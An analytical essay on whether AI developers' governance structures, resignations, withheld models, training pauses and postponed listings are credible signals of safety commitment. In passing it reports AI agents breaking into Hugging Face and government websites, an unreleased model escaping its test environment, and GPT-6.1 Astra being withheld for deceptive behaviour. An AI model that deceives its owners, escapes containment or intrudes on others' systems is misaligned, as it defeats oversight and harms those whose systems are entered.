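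Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised the company as outside lawyers, described the Trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority in April 2026 with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

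Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust holds a special class of stock that elects and removes most of the directors, currently four of seven. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the remaining directors. Public shareholders therefore cannot force the company to grow faster or to be more careful. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, whereas the Trust's stock has no expiry date. The Trust should therefore gain influence as founders leave.

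Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this might preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. In October, one of the five seats was empty, and two of the four trustees had joined since June. The four were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Trustees without the technical background to question a test result have to rely on the company's own staff to interpret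 it.

The Trust's power over a particular model is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. To stop a release that Dario Amodei wanted, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and those directors would then have to overrule or dismiss Amodei. This process could take weeks, while a company can release a model in a day. Frazier had also seen no explicit rule that the company must refer such a decision to the board. The Trust is therefore mainly a check on who runs Anthropic, although the company's safety policy requires the Trust's approval for certain Risk Reports.

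Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. That matters most when the people who run the company think the trustees are too cautious, which is the kind of dispute the Trust exists for. The employees might side with the trustees, but many employees own shares that could lose value in a long delay. So far, the trustees' only well-documented use of their power has been to appoint directors. Nobody outside the company knows whether the trustees have ever opposed Amodei on safety.

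### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a commercial company, OpenAI Group. The Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, although it owned 26% of the shares when the structure took effect in October 2025.

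The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. If it doesn't intervene, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision. The committee began in 2024 as an advisory group with Altman among its leaders (OpenAI, 2024). Engadget reported that OpenAI rebuilt it a few months later without him and put Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, in charge.

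In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had caused other delays by asking for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitors the restructuring, calls this encouraging. Sworn testimony is more credible than a press release, because lying under oath is a crime. But Kolter added that the company had not pushed back, and the public doesn't know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. A company has little reason to resist a delay of a few days, so these cases don't show what would happen if the committee tried to stop an important launch. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September doesn't show this either, because CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it only to OpenAI.

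The committee's main weakness seems to be its limited access to information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. On 27 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees linked suspicious activity by the agents to a security test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about this or about earlier failures to contain the agents. If nobody did, the committee had no chance to use its legal power to intervene that week.

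Most of the people who oversee the company also direct it. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and in the same trial he described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Until September, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a vote on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation then appointed Christiano on the same terms, about a month before its agreement with the attorneys general required it to have a second such director. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and would be hard to mislead about a technical risk. He also has some leverage, because a public resignation by someone with his reputation would badly embarrass the company.

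OpenAI's rules are harder to change than Anthropic's in one respect. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to changing the company's mission or weakening the Foundation's special shares, so officials have time to object. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as matters of "safety and security". OpenAI describes its structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The claim has some merit on paper, since the committee can stop a model directly, but the contract would be better evidence than OpenAI's description.

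### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in 2019 but dissolved it after little more than a week amid protests about its members. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Councils of the lab's executives and specialists review its models, but they answer to management. The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, have long held a majority of its shareholder votes.

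This is weak evidence of how careful DeepMind is. Alphabet earns most of its money from other businesses, so it can probably afford to delay a model more easily than OpenAI can. A company without a special board also cannot use one to look safer than it is. But outsiders have to judge the laboratory by its managers and their past decisions, and a new chief executive would make much of that evidence obsolete.

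### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's structure looked stronger than any of these. A nonprofit board controlled the company completely, and OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to view their money in the spirit of a donation.

That October Helen Toner, one of the six directors, and two co-authors published the CSET paper that applied the theory of costly signals to AI. It favourably compared Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, with the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT appeared to set off. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to Toner about the paper. He told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and regulators were investigating the company at the time. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis, and later said Altman had responded by misleading other directors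 to try to force her off the board.

Altman was right that a director's criticism carries weight. A director has good reason to protect her company's reputation, so her criticism is more informative than a rival's. Directors are also among the people best placed to judge the company, but they owe it discretion and cannot freely tell the public what they know.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

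The dispute over the paper was only one source of the directors' mistrust. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which suggests that for at least a year it had too little information to use its powers well. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. The episode therefore did not directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous model.

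OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. The employees could move to Microsoft, which also supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, and that would have left the board with little of value to control. The employees' loyalty to the chief executive may have been partly financial, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the sale depended on the company's survival.

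Another explanation puts more of the blame on how the directors acted. They had not prepared the staff or investors and explained almost nothing, so nobody had much reason to side with them. A board that published solid evidence of deception or danger might have held out. Both explanations are plausible, and a single case is not enough to decide between them. Either way, outsiders should find a threat to delay a model more credible than a threat to dismiss a popular founder, because a delay harms the staff much less and gives them less reason to revolt. In this respect, OpenAI's present committee has an advantage over Anthropic's Trust, whose main power is over the board.

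### Structures for display

In a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how an organisation can have an impressive structure that does not govern its work. Organisations set up the offices and procedures that outsiders expect because these bring legitimacy and money. If the procedures would get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them for display and carries on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It need not involve deceit, since the members of a safety committee may sincerely believe that the committee matters. But decoupled organisations tend to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between their procedures and their work.

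If a safety committee works, the company will release some models later than the chief executive proposed or with different safeguards, and will not release others at all. The committee will receive test results before each release decision and have staff who can check them. It should intervene more often or more forcefully as the models become more dangerous. If the committee is decoupled from the company's decisions, the company will decide as it would have without one.

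A lack of vetoes does not by itself show decoupling, because executives who expect the committee to refuse a release may never propose it. The committee would then be working well without ever issuing a veto. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to see abandoned plans and early drafts, or ask the engineers whether they had ever changed anything because of questions they expected the committee to ask.

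The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. The two formal delays suggest that its committee has some influence. But Not For Private Gain points out that the company's Preparedness Framework still dated from before the restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release, so employees who followed the written procedure would not have learned of that power. In its charter, OpenAI also still promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The company has said little publicly about how it would do this, and if nobody has prepared for it, the promise is a likely candidate for decoupling. There is too little public evidence to decide in Anthropic's case, because the Trust has had its majority only since April.

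### Employees who leave and employees who stay

Employees can see whether their managers take a safety committee seriously, and those who warn the public risk their income and careers, which is more than a company risks by publishing claims about itself. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said that his colleagues could see the dangers but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

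Coxon said he was leaving the industry, so he was not trying to help a new employer. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he saw the race well but perhaps had a less complete view of the safety tests. Outsiders don't know how much money he gave up.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. His admission may be better evidence than the resignation, because he runs the work in question and spoke while his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic has always talked openly about catastrophe, so the remark probably did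 him less harm than it would have done an employee of a more guarded company.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. That answer is weak evidence on its own, since a company could say this whether or not it was true, but OpenAI had just held back GPT-6.1, which supports it somewhat. Robinson was in a position to know what the reports left out. A specific account of an omission would be stronger evidence than a general verdict on the culture, because others could check it.

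Many departures are much weaker evidence. Days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving. The timing is suggestive, but it proves little without a stated reason. People also leave because they are tired or bored, or because they no longer need the salary.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is good, because safety researchers make a company's products easier to sell and their presence reassures regulators even if managers ignore their advice. The argument for staying is that the company would continue its work without them. It would lose the people most likely to report a bad result or refuse an order, and their replacements might be less careful. Hubinger agreed with much of Coxon's warning and stayed.

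Which argument is stronger depends on how much power the employees have. A single researcher who resigns can attract attention but is easy to replace. The 2023 revolt showed that several hundred employees can reverse a board's decision within days by threatening to leave together. Employees could in principle use the same threat to stop a dangerous release. Their joint statement of July 2026 contained no such threat, and employees with valuable shares may be slow to make one.

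If many cautious employees followed Bengio's advice, outsiders would find it harder to judge the companies' safety posture. Warnings would probably increase at first and then become rare, because few people inclined to give them would remain. The later quiet would be a sign of deterioration, though a regulator might mistake it for improvement.

### Shares, exit agreements and silence

A former employee's silence is reassuring only if they were free to speak. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman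 apologised. OpenAI said it would not take back earned shares, and it released former employees from the promise. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Such terms can make silence almost worthless as evidence. Suppose that 100 people leave a company and half of them have serious safety concerns. If they are free to speak and 60% of the worried ones do, 30 people give warnings. Of the 70 who stay silent, 20 are worried, or 29%, so a person's silence is some evidence that they are not worried. If the company instead threatens to take their shares and only 6% of the worried ones speak, 3 people give warnings. Of the 97 who stay silent, 47 are worried, or 48%, which is almost the same as the 50% an outsider would have assumed before hearing anything.

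The same threat means fewer people criticise the company in public, but it makes the remaining warnings more credible, because a person with a minor complaint or a grudge would rarely give up a fortune to air it. Kokotajlo's refusal was convincing for this reason.

Owning shares discourages criticism even without a written promise to stay silent, because a former employee with a large stake loses money if a warning lowers the company's value. Anthropic's listing will gradually weaken this deterrent for its staff, who will be able to sell their shares once any restrictions on early sales end. People who have sold will have less money at risk, so a warning from one of them will be weaker proof of conviction, but their silence will be more informative. Whistleblower laws can protect some of those who speak, but a company that wants its former employees' silence to count in its favour also has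 to publish its exit agreements and release everyone who signed a stricter one.

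## Withheld models, pauses and refused contracts

A developer that withholds a finished model, stops a training run or turns down a customer usually loses money, and outsiders can observe at least part of what it did. Such acts are therefore more promising as costly signals than a policy the company can rewrite or a committee it may ignore, though they can appear to have cost the company more than they did.

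Four questions help to judge a withheld model, a pause or a refused contract. How much income did the company give up? Who reports this, and can anyone else check it? Would a careless developer have done the same? Did the act also bring a benefit, such as publicity, new customers or protection from a lawsuit? A benefit lowers the net cost of the act, though it doesn't make the act insincere. If withholding a model costs 10 in lost sales and brings in 8 through publicity, the net cost is only 2, which a careless rival could also afford.

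### GPT-2, the first Claude and the GPT-4 system card

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Instead it began what it called a staged release, publishing a version about a twelfth of the size immediately and larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

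The delay cost OpenAI no revenue, because it did not yet sell access to its models, and it brought the company a great deal of attention in the year it began to look for investors. It did annoy researchers who expected laboratories to share their work, and some of them accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. By August two graduate students had built and published their own copy of the full model, so secrecy could not have lasted much longer. The best defence of the staged release is that OpenAI meant it partly as a rehearsal for more dangerous models. Rehearsing is worthwhile, but it is weak evidence of what a company will do when money is at stake.

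Dario Amodei, who co-led the team that built GPT-2, went on to run Anthropic. The company had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not launch it until March 2023. CSET's paper treated the delay as a successful costly signal in its case study of private companies. It classed the lost sales as installment costs, which Anthropic could not recover later, and argued that the company accepted them to promote better norms in the industry, not to win a larger market share afterwards.

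NDTV reports that Amodei has since given a similar account on a podcast. He said that an early release could have pushed other companies into launching models without proper safety checks, and that Anthropic lost its market lead by waiting.

There are several reasons to give the delay less weight than CSET did. The public learned the reasons for it mainly from Anthropic and mostly afterwards, so the delay could not reassure competitors when reassurance would have mattered most. Anthropic can also hardly have known in 2022 that it was passing up one of the most successful product launches in history, since even OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". This matters because how much a sender was prepared to lose depends on what it expected at the time. Some people have also speculated that people at OpenAI had heard about Claude before they launched ChatGPT. If so,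 the delay may have done little to prevent a race.

The delay also led some people to expect more restraint than Anthropic had promised. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, critics complained that it had broken a promise. Participants in an online discussion titled *Anthropic AI made the right call* tried to establish what it had promised. The investor Dustin Moskovitz said Amodei had told him that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier". Others recalled senior staff giving a similar impression in private, though nobody could produce a quotation. One participant concluded that Anthropic had not broken its deployment commitments. That may be right, but a company that lets people infer a promise from its conduct still gets some of the benefit of having made one, and it avoids the penalty if it then acts differently.

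OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. CSET found that researchers received it well but that it did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. In CSET's account, the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the card, though OpenAI had not intended that release as a signal. OpenAI had published no comparable safety testing for ChatGPT, presumably because customers were already using the underlying model. Competitors hurried to catch up after ChatGPT's release, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews.

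That is plausible, but the card might have failed to persuade people even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The staff time needed to write it was worth little compared with the income from GPT-4, and a careless developer could have written one too. OpenAI also spent more than half a year testing and adjusting GPT-4 between the end of its training and its release. That delay was roughly the same kind as Anthropic's, so the two companies differ less than they seem to.

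System cards have since become routine, so publishing one reveals even less about the publisher, and the contents matter more. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines the card for two models that Anthropic released in June 2026. It reports that some safety results had worsened, including the models' resistance to malicious instructions hidden in their input and their handling of users at risk of self-harm. Anthropic had disclosed these results, but beneath a reassuring headline. Simula's researchers found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and consider the problem industry-wide. To the companies' credit, this criticism relies on bad results that they published themselves.

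### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions, and Anthropic rejected its terms. The department then stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, as Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports. OpenAI reached its own deal with the department within hours.

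Anthropic's existing contract was worth up to $200 million, which a company of its size could afford to lose. The designation could cost it much more, because other defence suppliers might also have to stop using Claude. If Anthropic did not expect the designation, its refusal shows only that it was willing to lose the contract. But once it knew the penalty, it still did not accept the terms and went to court instead.

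The evidence for this sacrifice is unusually good because most of it comes from the Pentagon, an opponent with no wish to make Anthropic look principled. The dispute also produced court records that the company did not write. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The break was incomplete, since by April the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was reportedly using a newer Anthropic model.

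Anthropic's refusal to sign suggests that it cared how the military used its models, since a developer that didn't care would have signed. OpenAI's deal doesn't show that OpenAI didn't care, because its terms may have differed. The refusal probably won Anthropic some customers and recruits who dislike military surveillance, but a company seems unlikely to seek a legal fight with its own government for that reason.

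This is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss to keep limits on how customers use its products. It does not show whether the company tests its models well or would withhold a dangerous one. At about the same time, Anthropic was ending its promise to pause. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Atlas Daily, said that all the companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had always talked so much about safety.

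The military saw the refusal differently. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A developer needs this control to enforce limits on use, but a general may reasonably worry that the developer will use it during an operation.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic explained in the model's *System Card* (2026) that this ability would help both defenders and attackers. It therefore gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

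Anthropic had been worried enough to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. That wider use began on 24 February, the day the new version of its safety policy took effect. Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. Because the sacrifice was voluntary, it is better evidence of what the company's leaders wanted in April than compliance with a rule would have been. But it gives less assurance about the next model, because no rule obliges Anthropic to do the same again.

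Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. The more than 40 participating organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, and Anthropic gave participants $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic announced a price for participants of $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Because the credits are valued at Anthropic's own prices, they probably cost the company much less than $100 million to provide.

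Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for about nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model but automatically passes riskier requests to a weaker one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, its previous top line. (Days later the US government restricted access to it, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports, so its absence from the market for the rest of June is no evidence of Anthropic's own caution.)

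It is uncertain how much Anthropic could have earned in those nine weeks. Industry estimates put Mythos at about 8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a model that large is expensive to run. A company short of computing power might have limited access for that reason alone.

Outside testing confirmed much of the danger. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, a level at which no model could solve any before April 2025.

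The institute limited its conclusions to small, weakly defended systems, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial plant. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version was the first model to complete all of the institute's attack simulations. It also reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had improved faster than the institute forecast, even though the institute had already cut its estimated doubling time for such abilities from eight months to 4.7.

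Within two weeks, Mozilla had used the model to find and fix 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

Sceptics pointed out that some of the most dramatic results were less impressive than they sounded. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos took full control of a simulated browser in 72% of attempts, but nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which the browser's makers had already fixed. Without those two, the figure was below 5%. Another group tested eight openly available models, one of them tiny, on a flaw from Anthropic's announcement, and all eight identified it. These objections narrow the gap between Mythos and other models, but they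 don't show that Mythos was harmless. The institute's comparison also used tasks that Anthropic did not choose.

The slow pace of repairs is more awkward for Anthropic. In an update on the programme, the company reported that Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. But as of September, the finders had disclosed only about 10% of the flaws and maintainers had fixed fewer than 1%, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity. If the restriction was meant to give defenders time, nine weeks was far too short, and the public release depended almost entirely on the new safeguards.

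### The charge that safety warnings are marketing

Two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he summarised its pitch as "we have built a bomb" followed by "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group, and said OpenAI would err on the side of broader releases.

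Warning that a model is dangerous also advertises that it is powerful, an objection OpenAI had already faced over GPT-2. Scarcity makes customers want the model more, and a company that appears responsible may get lighter regulation and a higher share price. The objection is strongest when a warning doesn't require the company to give anything up. On 4 June Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for a share listing days before, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

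Fudan's article describes the report as calling on the major laboratories to slow or pause. The Center for AI Safety quotes milder wording, in which Anthropic wanted the world to have the "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after the report. The release is consistent with asking for an option, but it means Anthropic had so far given up nothing by asking.

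Restricting Mythos did cost something, and the details fit neither reading perfectly.

| Evidence | Expected if the warning was mainly marketing | Expected if it was mainly caution | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone revenue | Little or none | A loss the company chose to bear | Nine weeks without general sales, at an unknown cost |
| Who got access | Prominent and profitable customers | Whoever could best reduce the danger | Large technology companies and some maintainers of free software, with credits first and high prices afterwards |
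| Outside tests | Weaker results than the company's own claims | Confirmation of a serious danger | Confirmation for weakly defended systems, and doubts about some headline results |
| General release | Soon, with or without better safeguards | Once the safeguards were good enough | After nine weeks, with new safeguards that Anthropic itself judged sufficient |

The choice of partners is the hardest of these to interpret. The makers of the most widely used software are the right people to warn first, but they are also the customers AI companies most want. Anthropic later turned restricted access into a permanent programme, which can both reduce misuse and be good business. In October it announced three tiers for security professionals in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and moved the original partners into one of them.

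Outside confirmation rules out the charge that Anthropic invented the danger, but a company can still exploit a real danger for publicity. A real danger is probably more useful for marketing than an invented one, because independent experts will repeat the company's message without being paid.

The publicity makes the restriction weaker evidence that the developer is careful, even if the company was entirely sincere. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or merely seeking attention. If 90% of careful developers and 60% of attention-seekers would restrict a model like Mythos, the restriction raises the observer's estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to only 60%. If restricting a model brought no attention, so that only 10% of attention-seekers did it, the estimate would rise to 90%. Precautions that are unlikely to attract praise are therefore better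 evidence. The 24-hour review before internal use is a small example, although the public knows about it only because Anthropic mentioned it.

Altman's remark needs the same scrutiny. He runs Anthropic's closest competitor and had nothing to lose by describing a rival's caution as a sales technique. His image of a shelter sold for $100 million was also partly wrong, because $100 million was the value of the credits Anthropic was giving away, though it did charge for further use. According to Axios, OpenAI itself adopted a similar system and gives unrestricted access to its most capable cybersecurity models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners. OpenAI may have done so because the danger was real or because the marketing had worked, but Altman's objection is weaker because his company does the same thing.

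### OpenAI's shelved model and its training pauses

Five months after the remark, OpenAI withheld one of its own models, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had behaved deceptively. Gangwar reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites similar reporting by The New York Times.

The accusation of marketing fits this case much worse than it fits Mythos. Companies that need help finding flaws in their software will pay for a model that is dangerously good at hacking, but hardly anyone wants to buy a model that lies to its owner. The Wall Street Journal also reported the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which is unusual for a publicity campaign, although companies sometimes leak news on purpose.

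For the same reason, a careless developer might also have withheld the model. A model that oversteps its instructions can delete a customer's files or break into somebody else's system, so withholding it made commercial sense, especially after OpenAI's agents had already entered government websites. The decision to withhold Mythos is better evidence of caution, because a careless developer would have been tempted to sell it immediately.

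OpenAI's sacrifice also seems to have been moderate. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a new flagship on sale, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records. OpenAI probably lost a month or two of sales of an improved version, plus whatever work it could not reuse. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the test results that led to the decision. An independent evaluator could test both GPT-6.1 and its successor and report whether the deception had decreased. Without that comparison, customers can see that OpenAI waited but have to trust the company that the wait made a difference.

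The training pauses are harder still to check, because customers cannot see a training run. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported for TIME on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, described the pause as only partial. According to OpenAI's own statement, some training continued under stricter controls, which supports Deutscher's description. A reader who saw only TIME's headline could have thought OpenAI gave up more than it claimed.

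Even a partial pause costs money because it leaves computers idle. But OpenAI could use some of the free capacity for other work, and postponing a run costs much less than abandoning it. A careless company might also have paused after an embarrassing break-in, if only because a second one would have hurt it in court. The pause that OpenAI announced in September is somewhat better evidence of caution, since it came after the first emergency had passed. If the company published independently audited records of the computing power it used for training each week, outsiders could see how much it had slowed down.

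### The postponed share listing

In *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, Revell (2026) reports Altman's explanation for postponing OpenAI's share listing in September. Altman said that the company wanted to prioritize safety and alignment and that this was the wrong time to go public. His reasoning makes some sense. Public shareholders tend to punish a company that misses its targets, so a developer that expects to withhold models may prefer to stay private.

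However, Altman also said that OpenAI felt no pressure to list, according to Geo News' *OpenAI shelves public listing amid increasing warnings* (2026). The less the company needed a listing, the less it gave up by waiting. Private lenders were still willing to provide billions of dollars to OpenAI's backers later that month. OpenAI had only postponed the sale of its shares, so the delay may even prove profitable if their price rises in the meantime.

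OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to pause its IPO. *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) argues that safety was only one part of a "perfect storm" that included enormous computing costs, mounting losses, unstable valuations and public opposition to data centres. Hetzscholdt was writing on a personal blog without inside knowledge of the decision, but the financial pressures would have applied just as much to a careless developer. Berkowitz and Phifer noted that fears of an AI catastrophe had grown in the days before Altman spoke. Postponing at that point would have looked responsible even if the company's real reason was a weak case to investors.

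OpenAI's postponement of its listing is the weakest evidence of caution among these acts, and it also makes the company harder to judge. A company must publish audited accounts and a long description of its risks before it sells shares to the American public, and it can face lawsuits over false statements in them. Anthropic had to do this before its listing in November, and much of what outsiders know about who controls Anthropic comes from that filing. OpenAI can put off publishing the same kind of information for as long as it stays private.

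## What rivals learn from safety warnings

A developer that withholds a dangerous model usually explains the danger, and its competitors read the explanation too. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, software makers learned that they had serious flaws to repair, while OpenAI and Google learned that such a model was possible and that Anthropic already had one. Such knowledge can give rivals a reason to hurry, even when the warning is true.

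Developers react to news of progress elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. It is harder to show that a safety warning has had this effect. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted security specialists access to its models. But the programme had existed since February, and Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

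### A model of warnings and acceleration

Ding's mathematical model has two developers. One of them finishes a safety evaluation and privately learns whether it produced solid evidence of a dangerous capability. That developer also privately learns whether its own research has reached an advanced stage, where it leads but the rival could still catch up. A developer with evidence of danger is more likely to be at the advanced stage. In Ding's worked example, 20% of evaluations produce such evidence, and 70% of the developers that have it are advanced, compared with 10% of those that don't.

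A warning must include proof that the danger is real, so a developer without evidence has to stay silent, while one with evidence can choose whether to publish. The warning doesn't reveal how advanced the developer is. Publishing has a cost, such as the cost of outside validation or of removing details that would help attackers. In the example, this cost varies randomly between 0 and 12.

Defenders respond to a warning by patching software or tightening access, which lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points. The rival either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. If the danger is real, accelerating raises the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points.

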